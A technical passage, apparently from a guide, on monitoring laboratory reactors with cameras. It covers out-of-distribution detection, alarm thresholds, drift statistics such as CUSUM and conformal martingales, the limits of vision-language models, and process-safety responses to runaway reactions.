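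The only direct figure comes from the silicone study, in which Lin and colleagues counted how often a model couldn't give a confident judgement. The rate was 0% or 1% for both models at every prompt level. GPT-4o never declined to answer, even when it was wrong on more than half of the images. The prompts, as the paper describes them, don't offer "can't tell" as an option, so adding it might raise the rate. Still, this result is a good reason not to rely on a VLM to report when it is unsure.

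A laboratory can test whether abstention is useful on its own camera by asking the model about each image twice, once with two permitted answers and once with "can't tell" as a third. Suppose the model gets 40 of 200 images wrong when it must choose between the two answers, and abstains on 30 when given the third option. If it abstained at random, about 6 of those 30 would be images it had got wrong. If 24 are images it had got wrong, abstention is useful, because the error rate falls from 20% on all 200 images to 9.4% on the remaining 170. The test set should include a covered lens, fogged glass and a dark suspension, since a model might abstain on the first and still give confident answers about the other two.

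The model's stated confidence also needs testing, because the model generates "I am 95% certain" like any other text and won't necessarily be right 95% of the time when it says so. The installer can group test images by stated confidence and measure the error rate in each group. If answers at "95%" are wrong as often as answers at "70%", the software should ignore the number.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not reveal much of its uncertainty. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a compressed version of Qwen3 three times at each of three levels of randomness. It found 53–56% of the hazardous scenes on average. At the lowest level its scores didn't vary, so a model can evidently miss nearly half the hazards and still give consistent results. Rewording the question is a stronger test, because the large changes in *Chemist Eye* came from rewording.

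### Adding a VLM to an existing monitor

As a second check, a VLM has to catch hazards that the first monitor misses. Its overall miss rate is a poor guide to this:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(VLM misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose the foam monitor misses 10 of 100 hazard runs and the VLM misses 20. If the errors are independent, both miss the foam in about two runs. If the VLM instead misses six of the ten runs that the monitor missed, the second check catches only the other four.

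On a reactor, the vision-language model (VLM) and the first monitor are likely to make the same errors, because they use the same camera and both have trouble with glass. The VLM may still help when a hand covers the lens or solids form a crust, since the first monitor has no label for either. The installer should therefore run the VLM on the staged runs that the first monitor got wrong. Ten such runs are only a start, because even if the VLM catches all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of similar ones.

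False alarms can rule out using a vision-language model for continuous monitoring. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on LabHazVision imply that it wrongly flagged about 7.7% of the safe scenes. At one image a minute, that would be four or five false alarms an hour. In the benchmark, where more than a third of the scenes were hazardous, 87% of its hazard reports were right. If only one image in 1,000 showed a hazard, about 1% of its reports would be right.

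Letting the VLM confirm or reject the first monitor's hazard alarms can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch hazards the first monitor missed, and it can cancel correct alarms. If the VLM misses 14% of hazards, it might cancel about that share of the true alarms. It is safer to let the VLM add alarms or comments but never cancel an alarm.

Delay also matters. In the harder *Chemist Eye* test, the local models took 6–12 seconds to check lab coats and 12–18 seconds to check posture. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues consider delays of 3–10 seconds acceptable for a person on the floor, but they note that a solvent fire can spread faster than the robots can move away. Foam 8 cm below the vent and rising at 5 mm a second reaches it in 16 seconds. GPT-4o mini, which runs on the provider's servers, took about 2.4 seconds to choose positions for the robots. However, an online model requires sending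 data out of the laboratory, and the check stops working whenever the internet connection fails. The provider may also update the model, so the installer should fix the version where possible and repeat the tests when the version changes.

Because of these limits, the VLM is better suited to a narrow role. The first monitor and the OOD detector run on every image, and the software consults the VLM after an OOD alarm or at set intervals. After an OOD alarm, the VLM could suggest a cause, such as "a hand is covering the lens" or "there are solids floating on the liquid". The software should show the picture beside the text so that an operator can check whether the VLM has invented the detail. The hazard alarm should never wait for the VLM's answer. Only the questions at set intervals can catch a hazard that the first monitor misses in a familiar-looking scene, and they suit slow hazards, such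 as a missing lab coat, better than fast ones, such as rising foam.

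## Set the alarm threshold and track change over time

An OOD detector that runs on every image can raise many false alarms even if it is seldom wrong. Researchers often choose a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day, so this threshold would flag 43,200 normal frames a day. To get only one false flag a week, the installer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.7 in 10 million frames. Raising the threshold alone won't achieve this, because no laboratory has enough calibration images to locate that threshold.

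### A threshold from calibration images

The calibration set contains images from normal operation that the developer kept out of training. The *conformal p-value* compares a new image's OOD score s, from whichever method the installer chose, with the scores of the n calibration images:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few normal images look as unusual as this one. For a false-flag rate of 1%, the software flags every image with a p-value of 0.01 or less. With 999 calibration images, those are the images that score above the 990th smallest calibration score. At most nine calibration scores can match or exceed such an image's score, so its p-value is at most (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

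This works with any network and any score, but it assumes that the calibration images and the new image are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A normal image is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. If all the calibration images were taken in winter, the assumption fails on a bright afternoon in June, and the 1% rate no longer applies.

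With n calibration images, no p-value can fall below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 here. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes this limitation. A rate of 1.7 in 10 million would therefore require about six million calibration images, or a week of frames.

The 1% is also an average over many possible calibration sets, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out, but a laboratory has only one. With 999 independent images in that set, the laboratory's true false-flag rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. If the rate is far from 1%, the laboratory can't expect the error to even out over time, because it compares every new image with the same calibration scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the dependence this creates between p-values.

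Odd images in the calibration set cause the opposite problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that these images inflate later p-values, so the detector misses more outliers. Suppose 20 of the 999 images show a hand in front of the lens and have the 20 highest scores. The 990th smallest score then comes from a hand image, and the detector will miss about half of all later hands. Someone should look through the highest-scoring calibration images and remove those that show conditions not on the written list. But removing a normal image just because its score is high would make the threshold too low.

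This calculation does not ensure that the detector catches unfamiliar images. A detector that gave every image a random score would meet the same 1% limit. The installer still has to stage runs with new vessels, mixtures and lamps to measure how many unfamiliar images the detector catches at the chosen threshold.

### Several flagged frames in a row

The tanker-filling monitor accepts a new state only after five consecutive frames, and an OOD detector can use the same rule. If the threshold flags 5% of normal frames and the frames are independent, the probability that five given frames are all flagged is

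0.05⁵ ≈ 3 in 10 million

which works out at about 1.8 false alarms a week.

But a reflection that causes a false flag usually lasts for many frames. If the 43,200 daily flags come in three-second episodes of 30 frames each, there are 1,440 episodes a day, or one a minute, and each satisfies the five-frame rule. The table compares the two assumptions and shows how far foam rising at 5 mm a second travels during the software's delay.

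| Flagged frames required | False alarms a week, independent frames | False alarms a week, three-second episodes | Waiting time | Rise of the foam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 10,080 | 0.5 s | 0.25 cm |
| 20 | Practically none | 10,080 | 2 s | 1 cm |
| 50 | Practically none | None | 5 s | 2.5 cm |

In the earlier example, the foam takes 16 seconds to reach the vent. If responding to an alarm takes 10 seconds, the detector has six seconds to raise it, and the 50-frame rule uses five of those. Real episodes also vary in length, so some would last longer than even 50 frames. With a camera that takes one picture a minute, even a two-frame rule is too slow for this foam.

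An unfamiliar condition may not trigger a flag in every frame. If the detector flags half of the frames at random, it takes 62 frames on average to produce five flags in a row, or about six seconds at ten frames per second. A rule such as "eight of the last ten" tolerates short gaps, but it needs at least eight flagged frames instead of five.

Statisticians call this trade-off *quickest change detection*. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies it to predictions of how road users will move. The designer sets a minimum average time between false alarms, then looks for the method with the shortest detection delay. For foam, I would instead start with the longest delay the vessel allows, then see how many false alarms result.

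### Calibrating on whole runs

Separate runs of the reactor are much closer to independent than frames are, so the installer can reduce each calibration run to one number and set the threshold on those numbers. For the five-frame rule, that number is

M = max over t of min(s_t, s_(t−1), s_(t−2), s_(t−3), s_(t−4))

M is the highest value in the run of the lowest score in each group of five consecutive frames. The rule would have raised a false alarm in that run at any threshold below M, because five frames in a row scored at least M. Long reflections need no separate treatment because M already accounts for them.

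Setting the threshold at the largest M from 19 calibration runs limits the false-alarm probability to 5% per run, because a new normal run has a one-in-20 chance of having the highest M of all 20. At five runs a week, that means at most one false alarm every four weeks on average. A small laboratory can collect 19 runs, but not six million independent frames. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the same rank argument to limit false alarms per episode for robots.

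*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, presents this method alongside two alternatives. One sets a threshold for a single fixed moment, which doesn't help when foam can appear at any time. The other, Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among all the time steps. A four-hour run has 144,000 frames, so a 5% limit per run would leave 0.05/144,000 for each frame. The laboratory would need 2.88 million calibration runs to set a threshold for that rate. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm.

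If filling always causes splashes with high scores, a single threshold for the whole run has to sit above those scores, which makes the detector insensitive during the calm hours that follow. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a threshold that changes over time, based on the average and spread of the scores at each step of successful robot runs. On a reactor, the software would have to align the runs by process stage, because one filling may take twice as long as another.

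The 5% limit applies only to runs like those in the calibration set. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot starts a task that was absent from calibration. A new recipe may likewise push the false alarm rate above 5%, even if the written operating conditions include it.

### Comparing recent images with a reference

Some changes happen too slowly for any of these rules to detect. Lamps age, a film builds up on the lens and, as Hodge and colleagues note, a camera's mounting can degrade until it vibrates. Each image may look normal on its own even though the past month's images, as a group, differ clearly from those of the month before.

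A *two-sample test* compares two groups of images as a whole. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) does this with the features from an encoder. It starts from a measure of similarity between two feature lists a and b,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. With X for the reference images and Y for the recent ones,

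MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

If the groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within the reference, 0.62 within this week's images and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.12.

To test whether 0.12 is large, the software pools the images, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least that high. It should shuffle whole days instead of single images, because images from the same day are similar enough to make almost any two weeks look different otherwise.

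MMD also responds to changes in the chemistry, so a week of dark suspensions will differ from a week of pale mixtures even if the camera is working perfectly. To check the camera and lamps, the laboratory can photograph the clean, empty vessel every morning and compare only those pictures.

Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A laboratory that runs an independent test every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* that tests designed for fixed batches can lose their statistical guarantee or become inefficient when run continuously.

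### Adding up small deviations

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated readings. It adds up small deviations in the same direction:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is today's deviation from the reference mean, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The alarm triggers when S exceeds a limit h. The usual choices for detecting a shift of one standard deviation are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

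Suppose the software measures the brightness of the printed target beside the reactor every morning. In the reference period, the mean was 120 and the standard deviation was 2. Because an ageing lamp dims, we define z = (120 − reading)/2, which is positive when the reading falls below the mean.

| Day | Brightness | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
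| 4 | 118 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 119 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 117 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 118 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 117 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 118 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 116 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 117 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes on day 11, when no reading has yet reached the three-standard-deviation limit of 114. The sum also gives a rough start date and size for the change. It has been above zero for eight days, since day 4, and the estimated brightness over that period is 120 − 2 × (0.5 + 6.0/8) = 117.5.

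A textbook chapter on control charts, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in standard deviations | Cumulative sum | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With one reading a day, the cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten days and raises a false alarm about every 15 months. The single limit detects large shifts, such as a failed lamp, slightly sooner, so it makes sense to use both. But each additional chart adds false alarms. Four independent cumulative sums, for brightness, sharpness, camera position and the daily median OOD score, would together raise a false alarm about every four months.

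After someone replaces the lamp, the software can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero so that it detects the problem sooner if the repair didn't work. According to the same chapter, this reduces the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

These averages assume independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation. Daily readings of a target may roughly meet these assumptions, but readings from every frame would not, because a one-second reflection could push the sum over its limit.

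### Betting that something has changed

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises the standard cumulative sum for its strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. A *conformal test martingale* needs only exchangeability. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The software starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each new p-value by

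1 + ε(p − 0.5)

With ε = −1, the capital grows when p-values are small. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49, and one of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.51. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the capital is not expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often the operator checks the capital.

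Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested this by training models on data about white wines and then switching to red wines. When the score was the distance to the nearest training example, the capital reached 100 after a median of 29 red wines. With scores based on prediction errors, the median ranged from 55 to 720. The distance score doesn't require correct answers, so it is more practical for a reactor, but it also responds to harmless changes.

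The capital tends to shrink during long periods without change. If it has fallen to 0.001, it has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also raise an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier moment. This rule no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the average time before one is at least c observations. With one p-value per run and c = 100, the average is at least 100 runs.

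Hindy and colleagues used whole episodes of camera data from a flight simulator, in which an aircraft taxied along a runway guided by its camera. A neural network tried to tell new data from old, and the test's betting capital grew when the network guessed correctly. When the group added noise to the images, the alarm came after 14.92 iterations on average, compared with 38.10 for an ordinary conformal martingale. For a new airport, the averages were 21.73 and 62.80. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without a shift.

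A network that guessed correctly every time would still need 13 iterations to reach 100, so the result for noise is close to the fastest this bet allows. On a reactor with five runs a week and one bet per run, 13 runs take more than two and a half weeks. That may be fast enough to detect an ageing lamp, but it is too slow to be useful for detecting a hand in front of the lens. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends martingales for finding a change in the process, not as a replacement for screening individual observations.

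Hindy and colleagues also ran one martingale on the images and another on the model's outputs to find the cause of a shift. They expect a worn sensor to change only the images, and a new environment to change both. This distinction is useful but can mislead on a reactor. If a fogged lens makes the monitor miss foam, the outputs change too, and the fault will look like a new kind of reaction.

### The weighted version

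An ordinary martingale raises an alarm if the hood lamp is on more often than it was during calibration, even if the monitor works well under both lamps. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by weighting the calibration scores. If images under the hood lamp are now twice as common as before, the calibration scores for those images count about twice as much. A network estimates these weights as new data arrive. *WATCH* raises an alarm only if the weighted p-values still look wrong, either because the new images differ too much for weighting to help or because the correct labels for similar images have changed.

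The group tested this on CIFAR-10 by brightening some of the pictures:

| Brightening | Unaltered pictures in the stream | Ordinary martingale | Weighted martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | No alarm | No alarm |
| Level 1 | Over 50% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Level 3 | 40% | Not stated | Some growth, no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | Not stated | Alarm |

On three sets of tabular data in which the correct answers changed, both kinds of martingale raised an alarm after about 115–192 observations on average, while a method that tracked the errors directly took 475–813. These averages come from only five repetitions.

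The main obstacle to monitoring a reactor with the weighted martingale is that it needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and live video comes without labels. *WATCH* also includes a second martingale that uses only the inputs, which a laboratory could run without labels. But it detects any change in the images, so it lacks the main advantage of the weighted version.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theorem. Each p-value can be correct on its own while the sequence is not independent, and a bettor can then make money even though nothing has changed. Their counterexample gives an expected profit of 8.3% on some bets. The problem would be much worse in video, where twelve consecutive frames with a p-value of 0.01 multiply the capital by more than 100, so a harmless reflection could cause an alarm in 1.2 seconds. The p-values should therefore come from whole runs.

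### Harmless and harmful drift

The lamp in the example has dimmed measurably, but the monitor may still detect foam reliably. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore shifts that barely affect performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares the *source risk*, the expected loss under the original conditions, with the *running test risk*, the average loss since monitoring began. A shift counts as harmful if the running test risk exceeds the source risk by too much.

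An error rate averaged over the whole period responds slowly to a recent increase. If the monitor is wrong on 2% of images for 300 days and on 20% for the next 30, the average is still only 3.6%. A laboratory that wants to notice such an increase within a week should also calculate the error rate for recent days alone.

Measuring errors requires labels for only a sample of frames. Suppose a person checks 200 images a week, spread over many runs, and the monitor's normal error rate is 2%. An alarm set at nine or more errors would go off falsely in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off in about two weeks out of three. But most of these images will show a calm vessel, so the check could miss a complete failure to detect foam. A regular staged run with detergent foam tests for this failure directly.

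*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims to detect a rise in errors when no labels are available, which requires estimating the errors. Such estimates are least reliable where the laboratory most needs them. For example, DOBI estimated performance poorly under glass blur when its training had not included it.

For a known kind of drift, the laboratory can measure the harm in advance. It could dim the lamp in steps during staged foam runs and record the brightness at which the monitor starts to miss foam. If that brightness is 100, the dimming to 117 is harmless for now. The readings in the example fall by about 0.4 a day, so the lamp would reach 100 in about six weeks, which leaves time to replace it. A small change can be more harmful than a large one. If the camera slips by a few millimetres, the OOD score may barely change even though the top of the vessel, where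 foam matters most, has moved out of the crop.

### When the reference follows the fault

Updating the reference automatically can reduce alarms about harmless drift, but it can also hide a large, gradual change. Suppose the lamp's brightness falls by 0.02 standard deviations a day, and each morning's reading is compared with the mean of the previous seven days. Those seven readings are four days old on average, so today's reading is only 0.08 standard deviations below their mean. This barely affects the cumulative sum, although brightness falls by more than seven standard deviations in a year. Against a fixed reference, the deviation would reach one standard deviation after 50 days, and the sum would probably raise an alarm around then or soon after.

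Vovk and colleagues observed the same effect, which they call decay. Their p-values compare each wine with all the earlier ones, including the red wines that have already arrived. In some tests, the red wines eventually stopped looking unusual and the capital stopped growing, so an alarm that hasn't gone off by then may never go off.

A film of residue on a reactor's glass could stop raising the OOD scores in this way while the monitor misses more and more foam. The weighted martingale is partly protected because it uses correct labels, but a version without labels would adapt to the film. The laboratory should keep the original reference permanently and run one chart against it, even if another chart uses recent data. It should add new images to the recent data only after the monitor has found foam in staged runs under the new conditions. The absence of an alarm is not enough, because a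 detector that has adapted to a fault will not raise one.

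## Decide what an OOD alarm triggers and extend the coverage

An OOD alarm means that the monitor may miss a hazard, and leaves open whether there is one. The response has to be safe if the vessel is foaming and tolerable if someone has only switched on a lamp. Five responses cover most cases:

| Response | When it is enough | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | The monitor has passed staged runs in this condition | The hood lamp is on, and the monitor found the foam in tests under it |
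| Ask a person | Someone can look and act before the hazard develops | A chemist at the bench checks a fogged vessel |
| Rely on other sensors | Another sensor detects the same hazard early enough | Temperature probes guard against overheating while a hand covers the lens |
| Hold the next step | The mixture can stand safely for a known time | The software delays the feed until someone has looked at the dark suspension |
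| Bring the process to a safe state | The hazard develops too fast for a person, or nobody is there | The software stops the feed and keeps the stirrer and cooling on |

### How much time a person has

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to consider how much time there is to carry out an emergency measure. For an OOD alarm, the time left for a person to respond is

t_reply = t_hazard − t_detect − t_act

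In the earlier example, foam reaches the vent in 16 seconds. If the detector needs half a second, and the foam keeps rising for six seconds after the pump stops, 9.5 seconds remain to stop the pump. That may be enough for a chemist standing at the hood, but not for one who has to read a message on a phone.

Overheating is often slower, but someone still has to be watching. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes a technician who started heating a reactor and then went to work on another device. Within ten minutes the mixture had reached 56 °C, although the procedure called for 15–20 °C. He stopped the heating and stirring, but the safety disc burst shortly afterwards. A request for help therefore needs a deadline, after which the software brings the process to a safe state if no one has answered.

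The person also shouldn't have to walk up to a dangerous vessel. After a runaway reaction in Cork, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) called it unacceptable to rely solely on operators to approach an out-of-control reactor. Viewing a live picture on a screen elsewhere is safer, provided that the person can make out the contents.

The right response to an OOD alarm depends on the stage of the process as much as on the speed of the hazard. A dark suspension may trigger the alarm as soon as the chemist adds the black catalyst, before the feed has started. Delaying the feed at that point causes little disruption. If the same alarm came an hour later, the vessel would be full of reacting material. Margetts (1987) notes that the right emergency shutdown for a batch plant depends on the state of the process, and suggests that an industrial controller can select it.

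### Why stopping everything can be unsafe

Many reactions release heat. As the temperature rises, heat production grows exponentially, but cooling removes heat only at a linearly increasing rate, as the European Commission (2016) explains in a bulletin on runaway reactions. Beyond some temperature, the mixture heats itself faster and faster. Switching off the cooling or the stirrer makes this more likely. Without stirring, heat reaches the vessel wall more slowly and hot spots can form.

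In *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004), CCPS, the process-safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, instead advises adding at least one reactant gradually, at a temperature where it reacts almost at once. If cooling, power or stirring fails, the operator can stop the feed, and the vessel contains little unreacted material.

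A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a complete reaction releases 100 kJ into 0.5 kg of mixture, and that each kilogram takes 2 kJ to warm by one degree. If the cooling fails and no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = u × 100 / (0.5 × 2) = 100u

where u is the share of the reactant that is in the vessel but has not yet reacted. If the chemist added everything at the start, u is 1 and the mixture can heat up by 100 °C. With gradual addition and 5% unreacted, it heats up by 5 °C. For this reaction, the right response to an OOD alarm during the feed is to stop the feed and keep the stirrer and cooling running.

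Stopping the feed can come too late. In another accident recorded by ARIA, a technician switched off a temperature alarm at 10:03 and accidentally stopped a stirrer. Someone shut off the feed when the temperature surged, but the reaction still ran away at 11:16, probably because unmixed reactant had already built up.

Extra cooling can also be a mistake. CCPS warns that it slows the reaction and lets unreacted material accumulate. In the example, the temperature could rise by 50 °C if half the reactant is still unreacted in a cold vessel. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes a British dye factory where a reactor exploded in 1996, after the process had run for many years without a problem.

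Even a paused process needs a time limit. At Seveso in Italy in 1976, workers stopped a batch at 6 a.m. on a Saturday because the plant could not operate over the weekend. According to Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From The Seveso Environmental Disaster*, they left the mixture at about 158 °C without stirring, heating or cooling. HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976* puts the toxic release at about 12:37, more than six and a half hours later, and lists the interruption without stirring or cooling among the failings. Someone who knows the reaction therefore has to define the safe state for each stage and the longest time the mixture may stay in it.

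### Safety limits that don't depend on the camera

*Safe-SDL* proposes a way to enforce such limits in laboratories where AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes the laboratory by a list of values x, including temperatures, pressures, stocks of materials and progress through the procedure. Safe operation requires

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i

For a maximum of 80 °C, c is T − 80. A small program called the *safety kernel*, separate from the AI planner, checks every command against the limits. When the process approaches a limit or the situation is new, the system hands control to a person.

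A limit on temperature alone may act too late, so the framework also restricts how fast the process can approach it. It uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the limits, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With h = 80 − T and γ = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, and by 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C. If a planned feed rate would exceed this limit, the controller reduces the feed rate just enough to meet it.

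In the paper's example, an AI planner commands a robot to add all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the kernel rejects the command, and the planner changes it to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. A laboratory could also set the kernel to allow the next addition only if there is no OOD alarm.

The guarantee holds only if the controls are strong enough to keep the process within its limits. If too much reactant has accumulated, even full cooling may not be enough. The simulation must also represent the reaction well. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions, and these reactions are also likely to trigger OOD alarms. The paper presents a framework and case descriptions but no controlled test of whether the framework reduces accidents.

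### Backup sensors and the faults they share with the camera

Another sensor can replace the monitor only for the hazards that sensor can detect. The table is based on what each sensor measures, not on tests of the sensors alongside a camera.

| Sensor | Can detect | Can miss | Faults shared with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Overheating, loss of cooling | Foam, hot spots away from the probe | Power or network failure |
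| Pressure | Gas build-up, blocked vent | Foam that has not yet blocked the vent | Power or network failure |
| Weight | Leaks, wrong additions | Foam inside the vessel, overheating | Power or network failure, a knock to the bench |
| Gas | Escaping vapour of the kind it is built for | Foam, vapour that the hood draws away from it | Power or network failure |
| Infrared | Hot surfaces, fire | Contents behind glass | Power or network failure, a blocked view |

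None of these sensors detects foam early. An infrared camera such as the one in Chemist Eye can raise a fire alert, but ordinary glass blocks thermal infrared, so on a jacketed reactor the camera measures the temperature of the outer wall. If the dark suspension might foam, the laboratory can hold the feed or have someone watch the vessel, but it can't rely on a thermometer.

Sensor position matters too. In Himeji, Japan, in 2012, acrylic acid stood for too long in the hot upper part of a storage tank and began to polymerise. According to the European Commission, the tank had too few thermometers to detect this, and an employee noticed the problem only when white smoke came out of the vents. A camera would probably not have caught it sooner, because smoke was a late sign. The tank later exploded, killing one firefighter. CCPS recommends several temperature sensors in different places for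 fast, heat-releasing reactions, especially if the mixture contains solids, as the dark suspension does.

A reading also has to reach the person who needs it. HSE's *Explosion and fire at Shell, Stanlow. 20th March 1990* describes operators who saw a reactor's temperature climb and adjusted its jacket. Their screen didn't show the pressure, so they didn't know it was rising too, and the reactor ruptured.

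A power cut can disable the camera, lamps, backup sensors, stirrer and cooling together. According to ARIA, a transformer fire at a French pharmaceutical plant stopped the stirring and cooling, and one reactor had a runaway reaction. The plant then planned to study backup power for cooling, mixing, and temperature and pressure sensors. HSE's *Reliability of utilities* recommends an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a battery system, for critical instruments. The camera's lamps also need a UPS, because the camera can't monitor a dark room.

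Backup power can fail as well, whereas a pressure-relief disc needs no power. HSENI's *Industrial Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS) systems*, a notice from Northern Ireland's safety regulator, reports failures that cut power to both control systems and emergency shutdown systems. IChemE adds that some backup generators need a UPS to start. For this reason, HSE wants sites to test the whole backup system, including automatic start-up and switching. The laboratory could cut the reactor's main supply during a run with plain water and check what still works.

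### When people stop believing the alarm

Even a good OOD detector will mostly send people to vessels that aren't foaming. Suppose 2% of runs contain a condition in which the monitor misses foam, and the detector catches 80% of these runs and falsely flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 runs it raises 65 alarms, of which 16 are correct. If one in ten of those 16 runs actually foams, about 63 of the 65 alarms send someone to a vessel that isn't foaming, and an operator could reasonably conclude that the alarm is useless.

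IChemE describes a case at an oil refinery where staff considered the alarms unreliable and had no vehicle available, so they left the check to an operator's round about an hour and a half later. By then a pump was leaking crude oil, and a fire developed. Shortly before the accident in Himeji, the plant dismantled a process control system because it kept malfunctioning, and did not analyse how removing it would affect safety.

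These accidents show that people discount equipment they distrust. They don't show how many false alarms it takes, and neither involved an OOD detector. *Safe-SDL* also warns that too much information makes operators less vigilant, but gives no data.

It makes sense to sound only the alarms that require action and log the rest. The software can combine repeated alarms with the same cause into one, and show the picture beside the failed check or heat map. Silencing an alarm must not affect any equipment, as the stopped stirrer showed. The laboratory should also review what each alarm led to. If the same harmless lamp causes most of them, the laboratory can remove the lamp, or test the monitor under it and then add images taken in its light to the reference images.

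### From the dark suspension to new training runs

Suppose the dark suspension triggers an OOD alarm and the software holds the feed. A chemist then finds brown foam that the monitor had reported as "no foam".

After an OOD alarm, the software should first save the whole video of the run, including the minutes before the alarm, along with the OOD scores, the reactor log, the camera settings and the versions of both models. Saving only the flagged frames would lose the moment when the foam began.

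A person then labels the whole run without seeing the monitor's answers, which may have been confidently wrong.

Next, the laboratory looks for the missing factor by changing one thing at a time. It could stage foam on a pale suspension, on a dark solution without solids, and on the dark suspension with the exposure locked. If locking the exposure makes the foam visible to a person but the monitor still misses it, then the automatic exposure hid the foam and the training images also contained none like it. More training images would not have fixed the exposure problem.

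The new runs should show the dark suspension in the vessels and under the lighting conditions on the coverage list. They need to include calm runs as well as foaming ones, or the network may learn to classify dark liquid as foam. The laboratory also has to keep some runs out of training for the test. As before, a 5% bound on the miss rate requires 59 runs without a miss.

### What generated images can add

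Staging that many runs takes time, so a laboratory may want to generate some of its training images. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* tested this for air bubbles in pipette tips. A robot held each tip in front of a fixed camera and a black backdrop, which produced 3,202 usable images from about 7,000 attempts. An image generator then altered real photographs to show other colours, liquid levels and numbers of bubbles. It made 3,600 images in about half an hour for $68, and 3,022 of them passed checks.

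The team trained the same kind of network on five mixtures of 2,240 images each and tested it on about 480 real images. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Generated share of training images | Accuracy | Missed bubbles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.58% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 99.58% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 99.38% | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 99.17% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 85.03% | 26 | 46 |

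Replacing three-quarters of the real images with generated ones made almost no difference, while replacing all of them raised the errors from two to 72. But the 75% mixture still contained 560 real images, and the paper has no result for those alone. They might have been enough for this simple view, so it's unclear how much the generated images contributed.

The test was also easy in other ways. The real images all came from one robot and camera, and the team split them at random. An existing classifier labelled most of them, and people reviewed fewer than 10%, so its confident mistakes could have entered both the training and test labels.

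Screening the generated images would be a bigger problem for foam. The team generally kept a picture only if the existing classifier agreed with its intended label. A monitor that fails to detect brown foam on a black slurry would reject correct pictures of it, which are the most useful ones for training it. A chemist would have to screen the foam pictures instead.

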